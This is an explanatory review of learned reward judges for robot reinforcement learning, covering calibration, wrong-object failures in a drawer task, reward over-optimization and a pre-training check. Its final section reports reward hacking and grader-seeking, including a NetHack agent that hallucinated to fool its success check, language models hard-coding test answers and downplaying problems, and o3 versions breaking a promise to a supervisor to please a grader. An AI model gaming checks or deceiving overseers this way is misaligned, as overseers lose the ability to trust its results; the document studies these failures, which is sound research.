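Compared with the direct answer, the threshold removed six false positives but rejected five more real successes. The number of correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26, but the share of accepted rollouts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%. The true-positive rate fell from 68% to 45% and the false-positive rate from 44% to 11%, so J rose from 0.24 to 0.34.

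This trade-off suits VLAW because imagined rollouts are easy to generate and the policy imitates only the accepted ones. The system has to generate 1.5 times as many rollouts to collect as many real successes as before. Missed successes would be a bigger problem if every attempt ran on a physical robot, or if the algorithm also learned from rejected rollouts.

The threshold can still accept failed rollouts. The original policy drew a circle on a whiteboard in only 22% of attempts. If the error rates in the table applied to this task, real successes would make up 30% of the rollouts accepted by the direct answer and 54% of those accepted by the threshold. The 54% figure is rough because the threshold accepted two of only 18 failures, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

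VLAW's average success rate over five tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8% after two rounds of practice. A policy that imitated only successful real rollouts reached 75.2%, so the judged imaginary data added 11.6 points. The experiments did not include a policy trained on the direct answers, so it is unknown how much of this gain came from the threshold.

### Fewer false positives without better confidence

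Changing the threshold changes the judge's verdicts but not its probabilities, so the AUROC and the calibration error stay the same. The 40 rollouts give a rough idea of how well VLAW's probabilities predicted success, assuming that the judge's direct answer was "yes" whenever its probability exceeded 0.5. Above 0.8, 10 of 12 rollouts succeeded, compared with 5 of 11 (45%) between 0.5 and 0.8 and 7 of 17 (41%) below 0.5. Below 0.8, the probability therefore did little to predict the outcome.

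Calibration matters because it would allow the user to choose the threshold from the costs of the two errors. If a false positive does c times as much harm as a missed success, the best rule is to accept a rollout when

p > c ÷ (1 + c),

where p is its true chance of being a success. A threshold of 0.8 is right if a false positive is four times as harmful. With a miscalibrated judge, the same threshold corresponds to some other ratio, which the user can find only by labelling rollouts.

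Rewording the instruction has less predictable effects than moving a threshold, because it changes the judge's probabilities and can also change the ranking. But Demo2Reward's search scores instructions only on the judge's answers of 1 and 0, so it doesn't select for accurate confidence.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the form of a question can alter a judge's errors. The benchmark tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, and one task was to identify when the robot lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to compare two moments, it found 35.5% of the setbacks, and 32.6% of those it reported were real. When it saw the whole video in order, it found only 24.4% of the setbacks, but 73.6% of those it reported were real. All seven general-purpose VLMs tested shifted in the same direction.

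### Training a model to know when it is unsure

Several recent methods train the confidence itself. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) penalizes a VLM by the Brier score, the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

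The model outputs separate confidence scores for its perception and its reasoning, which are combined with a harmonic mean. A low perception score therefore keeps the combined score low even when the reasoning score is high. For example, 0.3 for perception and 0.9 for reasoning give 0.45. No labels exist for whether the model saw correctly, so the training estimates this from how much the model's output changes when most of the image is masked and how uncertain the model is about the next word. Across thirteen visual question benchmarks, the average calibration error of Qwen3-VL 4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098. Its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.524 to 0.763.

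*SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar penalty with a reward for abstaining when most of the model's attempts at a question fail. If its confidence is below 0.5, the model zooms in on part of the image and tries again, and it abstains if it is still unsure. On difficult yes-or-no questions about which objects an image contains, the model's calibration error was 0.085, compared with 0.272 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Neither method has been tested as a reward for an agent.

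Work on robots has mostly calibrated confidence for use while the robot acts. *VLAConf* (2026) derives a probability of success from the internal features of the robot's policy. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a calibrated VLM to help steer a policy. It calibrates the VLM with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the model's set of possible answers contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 85%. This guarantee depends on the examples coming from the same distribution as the test cases, as the 80 used here did.

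Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, study the confidence a robot reports throughout an attempt. They prove that the confidence with the lowest Brier score over time equals the policy's value function, which here is the chance that the current policy will succeed from the robot's present situation. This confidence goes out of date during training, because a better policy is more likely to succeed from the same situation. A judge of finished rollouts avoids this particular problem, because the correct verdict on a given rollout, such as whether the drawer was closed, is the same whichever policy produced it.

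*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of confidence in a reward. RARM is a small visual model that compares short clips of an attempt with clips from one successful demonstration and uses the position of the best match to estimate progress. The policy receives a reward only if that position is further along the demonstration than any previous best match and the match is strong enough to meet a threshold computed from the demonstration.

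RARM gave a failed attempt at folding a cloth half as much total reward as a successful one. Without the confidence threshold, it gave the failure 1.89 times as much as the success. Policies did worse on the two simulated tasks where Yang and colleagues removed the threshold. A threshold that was too strict also hurt, because it withheld reward for real progress. On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on 30 attempts with RARM's reward handed over an object in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 when trained with a plain success signal. RARM's confidence measures the strength of a visual match and isn't a calibrated probability of success, so the experiments support withholding uncertain rewards but don't show what calibration would add.

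### Failures that no demonstration contains

Demo2Reward takes all its failure examples from successful demonstrations, so they show a robot that is doing the task correctly but hasn't finished, not one that drops the can or puts it in the wrong container. The seven general-purpose VLMs in Liang, Lin and colleagues' benchmark detected lost progress fairly often after a drop. After a misplacement, they reported a setback barely more often than they did overall, probably because a neat placement looks like progress. Clips from correct demonstrations can't show whether a new instruction has fixed this problem.

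A judge's accuracy can fall sharply when the robot is far from the positions shown in demonstrations. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen VLM on images from a task in which a robot closes a tap. When the robot arm was close to its position in expert recordings, the VLM judged every success and failure correctly. When the arm was far from those positions, the VLM recognized 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures. It therefore accepted 20% of the images whether or not the tap was closed, so J was zero and its verdicts gave no information about success.

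Their remedy, VLMeg, restricts the judge to cases it can handle. A video generator produces a video of the task succeeding from the current starting position. The VLM judges an attempt only if some moment of it resembles the end of that video, and then it judges the most similar moment. VLMeg beat five other reward methods, including RoboReward and Robometer, on all twelve MetaWorld tasks, although it also rewards the policy for following the generated video. However, a robot that succeeds in an unfamiliar way may not be judged, and would then get no reward for success.

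Demo2Reward could also overfit the wording of its instruction to the demonstrations. Ten searches of 100 steps try up to 1,000 instructions on the same three demonstrations, and the error rates in the table come from those demonstrations too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* that paraphrasing the instruction can flip a reward model's verdict on identical behaviour between failure and success, so some instructions may score well by luck.

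Some of the instructions that Demo2Reward found misdescribe the task or the scene. For a task in which the robot closes a box with its cover, two of the three instructions require the box to be off the table, and one of those never mentions the cover. Another instruction calls a blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such descriptions match how the judge perceives the scene, and policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. They also warn that the method could overfit if the scene looks different during training, and they propose adding camera angles or keeping the new wording close to the original.

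The best evidence that the corrections hold beyond the demonstrations is that the trained policies improved, both in simulation and on the real arm. The training algorithms may have made this easier. IBRL keeps the imitation policy's actions among its options, and RLPD, which was used on the real robot, takes half of every training batch from demonstrations. Both therefore pull the policy towards behaviour on which the search had tested the judge, although this wasn't enough in the nut task. A policy that explores more freely would be a harder test of the corrections.

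In the first round, VLAW fine-tuned its judge on about 250 labelled real rollouts from the policy, including failures. It didn't repeat this in the second round, by which time the policy's average success rate had risen from 46% to 74% and the remaining failures may have looked different. Labelling a new sample of the policy's rollouts in each round, a check like the one in CriticHack, would show whether the judge's error rates had changed.

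## CriticHack: success and failure rising together

In the nut-on-peg task, the policy's reward rose but it never succeeded, so a few test rollouts were enough to reveal the problem. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that counting successes doesn't reveal. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the judge. After training, the policy opened the middle drawer more often, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by about as much. They call this a wrong-object failure, meaning that the robot performs the instructed action on a different object.

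### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

A rollout counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer didn't reach that point and the upper drawer, which was partly open from the start, opened more than 20 millimetres further. Most other failed rollouts made little progress of any kind. The labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer never received.

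The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. Each training run then trained it for 5,040 rollouts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of each rollout. In the control runs, the reward was instead how far the middle drawer had opened in the simulator. Luo and colleagues tested every policy on the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

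| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in every Robometer run. With the ground-truth reward, the change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. The difference between the two rewards was 9.2 points (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three more runs with each reward on another machine gave a similar result.

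Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer to give no credit for performing a different task. But two tasks drawn at random from a million videos usually differ much more than two tasks in which the robot opens different but similar drawers. Robometer could therefore have learned to distinguish most tasks without learning to tell similar drawers apart.

The effect was smaller for a second starting policy, which had already been trained with both reward models. Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a ground-truth reward raised success by 13.3 points and barely changed wrong-object failures. Because the test seeds were fixed, Luo and colleagues could track how the outcomes of individual rollouts changed. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became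 wrong-object failures. Training had mostly turned ineffective attempts into effective ones, though some of these were on the wrong drawer.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka arm without further training, for 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
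| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The improvement in success under Robometer is less certain, because its interval includes zero.

### One AUROC for two kinds of failure

People who train with a learned reward usually check before training that it separates successes from failures, and after training that the success rate has risen. Robometer passed both checks. On the starting policy's rollouts, its AUROC was 0.850, meaning it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

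That figure averages two very different comparisons. Against the other failures, successes had an AUROC of 0.914. Against wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall AUROC weights each comparison by its share of the failures:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ was 72 ÷ 424 = 0.17, and

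0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85.

The overall AUROC on these rollouts depends mostly on the easy failures, in which the robot achieves little. If a judge ranked the other failures as Robometer did, it would score 0.76 even if it ranked every wrong-object failure above every success. Ranking every wrong-object failure below every success would raise the score to 0.93.

To find out what Robometer had misjudged, Luo and colleagues rescored stored rollouts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores fell to about 0.01, so the instruction did affect them. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that opened the top drawer should have scored higher than those that opened the middle one, but they averaged 0.60 and the others 0.75. The score depended on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B also scored the middle drawer slightly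 higher when the instruction named the top one.

### Accurate rewards and poor policies

A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) states the general problem. A learned reward with low error on its training data does not guarantee low regret after optimization. Regret measures how much true reward a policy misses. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it for policies that stay within a set distance of the starting policy:

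regret = (best − achieved) ÷ (best − worst).

Each term is an average true reward, so regret is 0 for the best policy within that distance and 1 for the worst.

Exact regret is hard to compute, so Wen and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain that a policy achieved. They trained ten reward models for language models on data with different numbers of flipped labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward. A reward model's accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 when the model was used only to pick the best of several answers, and at 0.64 when it was used to train a policy with PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

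One reason is that accuracy depends only on ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its rewards barely differ, as they do for the judge that gives every success 0.51 and every failure 0.49.

On real robots, the evidence that more accurate judges train better policies is mixed. In the simulations behind RoboReward, a judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the policy's performance. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared five versions of Robometer on three tasks with a real arm. Across the 15 combinations, the trained policy's success rate had a correlation of only 0.24 with the judge's AUROC and 0.40 with the judge's ranking of whole rollouts. With so few combinations, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The offline scores did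 identify the worst case, in which training on the original Robometer cut success at stacking cups from 45% to 5%. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer scored the task as about half complete before the robot had moved any.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

Luo and colleagues explain their result with a standard model of training, KL-regularized optimization. The policy gains from a higher reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

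average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(p ÷ p₀) over the new policy's rollouts, where p is a rollout's probability under the new policy and p₀ is its probability under the starting policy. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the starting policy, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the total. The quantity r − β ln(p ÷ p₀), where r is the rollout's reward, must therefore be the same for every rollout. Solving for p gives

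p = p₀ × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new policy is the old one with each rollout reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Adding up the rollouts with a given outcome gives

new share = old share × (average of exp(r ÷ β) for that outcome) ÷ (average of exp(r ÷ β) for all rollouts).

When β is large, exp(r ÷ β) is close to 1 + r ÷ β, and the formula becomes

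new share ≈ old share × (1 + (outcome's mean reward − overall mean reward) ÷ β).

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent if its mean reward is above the overall mean. Failures can therefore become more frequent even when they score lower than successes, as long as they outscore the average rollout, which is easy when most rollouts achieve little.

In the drawer task, for example, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and about 0.18 for other failures, with an overall mean of 0.32. If we simplify by giving every rollout the mean reward for its outcome, the formula with β = 1 multiplies the share of successes by 1.35, of wrong-object failures by 1.31 and of other failures by 0.85. The table shows the resulting shares and the shares under stronger optimization.

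| Strength of optimization | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| β = 0.3 | 38% | 28% | 33% |
| β = 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as they replace low-scoring failures. In this simplified version, wrong-object failures start to decline only when almost no low-scoring failures remain.

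Real scores vary within each outcome, and the exponential gives extra weight to the highest. Luo and colleagues therefore reweighted the starting policy's 512 actual rollouts, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. The formula then gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, compared with 10.0 and 10.2 measured over eight runs. It was less accurate for a reward based on a classifier trained on the simulator's labels, predicting a 33-point increase in success when the policy gained 16. PPO only approximates the ideal solution and can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

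Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the false belief earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the formula predicts.

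### When success falls as well

Earlier research on over-optimized rewards mostly looked for a different symptom, a true reward that rises at first and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As a policy trained on one of the small models, its gold reward followed the curve

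R = d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at ln d = a ÷ b − 1, and beyond that point further training makes the policy worse. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from moving as far but didn't improve the gold reward at any given distance. Luo and colleagues found something similar with Robometer. Wrong-object failures had grown further at each checkpoint as the policy moved away from its start, so gentler training would only have delayed them.

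Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how far a policy can usefully move. In their theory and experiments, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which allows about twice the KL divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. This result concerns errors that come from limited or noisy comparisons. A reward model that can't tell two drawers apart would need comparisons that depend on the difference.

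The exponential formula also explains how success can fall. As β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring rollouts matter, whatever the averages are. In the experiments with the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues tested strong optimization by freezing the policy and training only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to turn into movements. In one run with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. The selector had concentrated on the sequences with the highest scores.

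### Predictions for a stacking task

Luo and colleagues came up with the explanation after seeing the drawer results, so they tested it on a second task. A robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Half of the starting policy's 48 demonstrations stacked the decoy, and the policy chose a cube mainly by its position. A decoy stack therefore replaced a correct stack rather than an attempt that stacked nothing. Here, the formula predicts that decoy stacks will become more common if they score higher than correct ones.

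Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second of two positions. With a nearly red decoy in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common. They rose from 20% to 69% of rollouts over three training runs, whereas a ground-truth reward eliminated them.

When the two cubes were swapped, correct stacks scored higher than decoy stacks, and decoy stacks were predicted not to increase. They fell from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, the target was back in its original position, but the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer gave stacks of the blue decoy low scores. Because the policy chose the same position whichever colour the decoy was, the combined scores favoured the target's position, and decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Success rose to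 88% in the swapped arrangement and 84% in the third.

The predictions depended on knowing what a decoy stack would replace. In both arrangements where decoy stacks disappeared, they had initially scored above the average of all rollouts (0.52 against 0.34, and about 0.45 against 0.30), so the simpler rule from the drawer task would have given a false alarm each time.

### A check before training

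The same reasoning gives a test that a laboratory can run before it trains a policy:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation seeds.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the rollouts with the proposed reward.
4. Reject or change the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace.

In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout, but in the stacking task it could replace only a correct stack. The table shows the result of the check in all nine studies. The last two numeric columns give the percentage of wrong-object failures before and after training.

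| Task and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, rollouts it could replace | Prediction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | growth | 14% | 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | growth | 14% | 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | growth | 14% | 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | growth | 17% | 20% |
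| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | no growth | 14% | 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | growth | 20% | 69% |
| Stacking, cubes swapped | 0.52 | 0.73 | no growth | 18% | 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | no growth | 18% | 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | no growth | 20% | 0% |

All nine predictions held. The rise from 14% to 16% in the fifth row is no larger than the rise with the ground-truth reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, all except those in the first and fourth rows. Three of the seven were for growth and four for no growth, so a rule that always gave the same answer would have been wrong at least three times.

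The experiments with the frozen policy covered a wider range of conditions, including a different reward model. Wrong-object failures clearly grew in 11 of 29 settings. In the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could apply the formula, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of 0.89. They again set β from the reward gain reached in training, so this result tests the formula more than it tests the advance check.

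The check needs 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, compared with 5,040 rollouts in one training run. For a physical robot, a person can label them from video. Luo and colleagues did this calculation for the 120 hardware trials of the starting policy. Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for the wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have predicted the growth in wrong-object failures they observed on the robot.

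### Scoring the scene with the other objects put back

If a reward fails the check, its score for moving the wrong object must be lowered. Luo and colleagues lowered it without labels or retraining. After each simulated rollout, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the eight frames again for Robometer to score. If the instruction was to open the middle drawer and the robot opened the upper one, the new frames show both drawers shut.

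This re-rendered reward lowered the average score of wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training policies on it raised their success rate by 14.1 points and their wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the new drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer reward, and succeeded about as often.

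Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Two simpler repairs failed. One subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. The other gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved by more than a millimetre. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, and training on this rule reduced successes to 25 out of 512.

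A small classifier trained on 384 labelled rollouts also worked, raising success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave nearly identical results, so Robometer added no measurable benefit once the labels were available.

### Failures outside the check

The check covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. A rollout in which the robot opens the right drawer but scratches the cabinet would count as a success at every step. The starting policy must also produce the failure often enough to measure. A failure that occurs once in a thousand rollouts has only a 40% chance of appearing among 512. A failure that the policy discovers during training can't appear in the starting policy's rollouts, though repeating the check during training would help if the new failure is of a known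 kind.

Re-rendering puts the unnamed objects back in place, which removes the reward for moving them but also hides any damage from the judge. If the robot opened the middle drawer and knocked a vase off the cabinet, the judge's image would still show the vase in its place. This did no visible harm in the drawer task, since policies trained on the re-rendered reward disturbed the upper drawer about as often as those trained on ground truth.

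The repair also needs a simulator that can restore each moment of a rollout, which a robot practising in a real kitchen doesn't have. Luo and colleagues trained policies on only two simulated tasks and used the real arm just to test the drawer policies. For judges that must work from real video, they recommend adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

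Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that adding failures to Robometer's training can improve real-robot learning. They tested four sources: failures that an operator acted out with the arm, rollouts of an existing policy, videos of people, and simulated attempts. With five or ten recordings per task, each source raised average success after training from 40% to between 60% and 73%. But judges trained on 20 policy rollouts per task ranked attempts less accurately than the original Robometer did, possibly because they were trained for longer. The simulated failures included missed grasps, early releases and misplaced objects, but none in which the robot performed the right action on the wrong object.

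## What agents learn to aim at

A judge's errors can make a bad behaviour more frequent, as they did when a robot learned to open the wrong drawer. They might also teach the agent to aim for the judge's approval, whatever the user wanted. If training has only reinforced a bad behaviour, further training with a better judge that doesn't reward it should make it rarer. An agent that aims for approval would also behave well under the better judge, but it might stop behaving well as soon as nobody was judging it, so this harm needs a different repair.

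### Two aims with the same reward

Where the judge is right, a robot takes the same actions and earns the same reward whether it aims to "put the mug in the drawer" or to "get the judge to say that the mug is in the drawer", so training can't favour either aim. Where the judge errs, training can favour only the aim of approval. Suppose the judge can't see into the drawer in one kitchen in twenty. A robot that aims at the task succeeds there half the time. A robot that aims at approval can drop the mug behind the counter, shut the drawer and get the full reward every time. If the two do equally well elsewhere, the approval-seeking robot earns 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 more per attempt. The difference is small, but training keeps favouring approval-seeking for as long as the error lasts.

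False negatives can have the same effect. If the judge rejects a correct but unusual way of closing the drawer, a robot that aims at approval will use a method the judge accepts.

With a more accurate judge, an agent gains less by seeking approval instead of doing the task. An observer also has fewer chances to tell the two aims apart, and would have none with a perfect judge. Better judges should therefore reduce the first harm, but they can't show that an agent has avoided the second.

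### Habits in place of aims

Training may teach an agent habits tied to particular situations instead of either aim, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing language models in these terms and repeats an example from Turner. An AI might have learned, roughly, "if there is trash near the centre of the view, grab it". It would then collect trash without having a clean room as a goal or any idea of reward.

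The robot that put its hand between the object and the camera could have learned a habit of this kind. We can't tell from its behaviour during training, because a habit and an aim can produce the same hand position. We would expect them to produce different behaviour when something changes after training.

| Change after training | Aims at the task | Aims at approval | Has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
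| The camera moves to the other side | Grasps the object | Hides the object from the new angle | Puts its hand where it did before |
| The robot learns that the judge now weighs what it lifts | Grasps the object | Grasps the object | Puts its hand where it did before |
| The robot learns that nobody is judging | Grasps the object | Has no reason to do either | Puts its hand where it did before |

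The table is simplified, since a habit might depend on what the camera shows, and one agent could combine all three rows. The second and third rows also apply only to an agent that can learn facts about its judge without being retrained on that judge's rewards.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current language models' misbehaviour as something between a set of habits and the pursuit of a general aim. The models hard-code the answers to tests, train on test data and play down problems to score well. The essay calls this misbehaviour "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly consistent with a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Seeking reward is only one possible motive in that family, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

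### An agent that hallucinated its goal

An experiment with the dungeon game NetHack shows how inventive a policy can be, but it doesn't establish what the policy aims at. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) had the language model Llama 2 choose the better of two short messages printed by the game, such as a note that a door has opened. Llama 2 received only text, not images. A reward model learned from these choices, as in RL-VLM-F. Agents trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than agents trained directly on the score.

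In a harder task, the agent received a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. With the task reward alone, the agent learned nothing, because an untrained agent never gets that far. When Klissarov and colleagues added the language model's reward, the agent began to complete the task, often without going near the Oracle. It survived long enough to find a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees creatures in false and changing shapes. The agent then stayed close to another monster, without attacking it, until that monster looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success relied on what the agent saw, so the agent received the reward.

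Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, in which two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to misaligned behaviour together. A likely explanation is that the language model's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and these skills let it reach a flaw in the other reward that a weaker agent could not. Agents that learn from vision-language models often receive a second reward, such as the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Testing the two rewards separately could miss this kind of problem.

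The agent altered its own perception to satisfy the check. That looks like an aim, but a long chain of habits would also explain it, because the agent did this in one game, under one check, after a great deal of practice. The agent could learn that the check had changed only by training on the new one, so we can't use it to test the second and third rows of the table.

### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

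A language model can learn about its grader by reading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to test for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

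Telling a model what the grader rewards is a poor way to test for reward-seeking, because capable models suspect that such statements are part of a test. A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what it aims at. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that two o3 versions discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to provoke this, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

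Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented articles, memos and transcripts, about 4,600 for each belief, written as though the belief were true. The documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI model acting on that preference, so the model had no such behaviour to copy.

A single belief would not be enough. A model that has learned that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, might write more of them because it assumes that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences, then trained a second copy of the model with the preferences swapped. The measure is

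grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants them and the grader doesn't).

A gap of zero means the grader and the other party have equal influence on the model, and a positive gap means the grader has more. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Two other coding-style choices, about quotation marks and error handling, worked the same way.

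The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others. Gaps for pairs without the grader stayed comparatively flat and near zero. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to everyone whose wishes the documents described.

The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran the same test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but its coding task then turned out to be impossible without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

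| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages near 0 or 100 can't move much further in that direction, so the paper's main measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that a behaviour occurs and the probability that it doesn't. On that scale, the gap in the table grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

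Højmark and colleagues also applied the measure to models whose leanings they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. In a version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to cheat, but less thoroughly.

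These results are hard to explain by fixed habits. A habit of breaking promises in coding tasks would have appeared in both copies of the late model, but one of them nearly always kept its promise after reading that graders value honesty. The model could still have a broader habit of pleasing graders, but only in settings like its training. Højmark and colleagues tested only coding and a few office-like tasks, and they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting. Their test also doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

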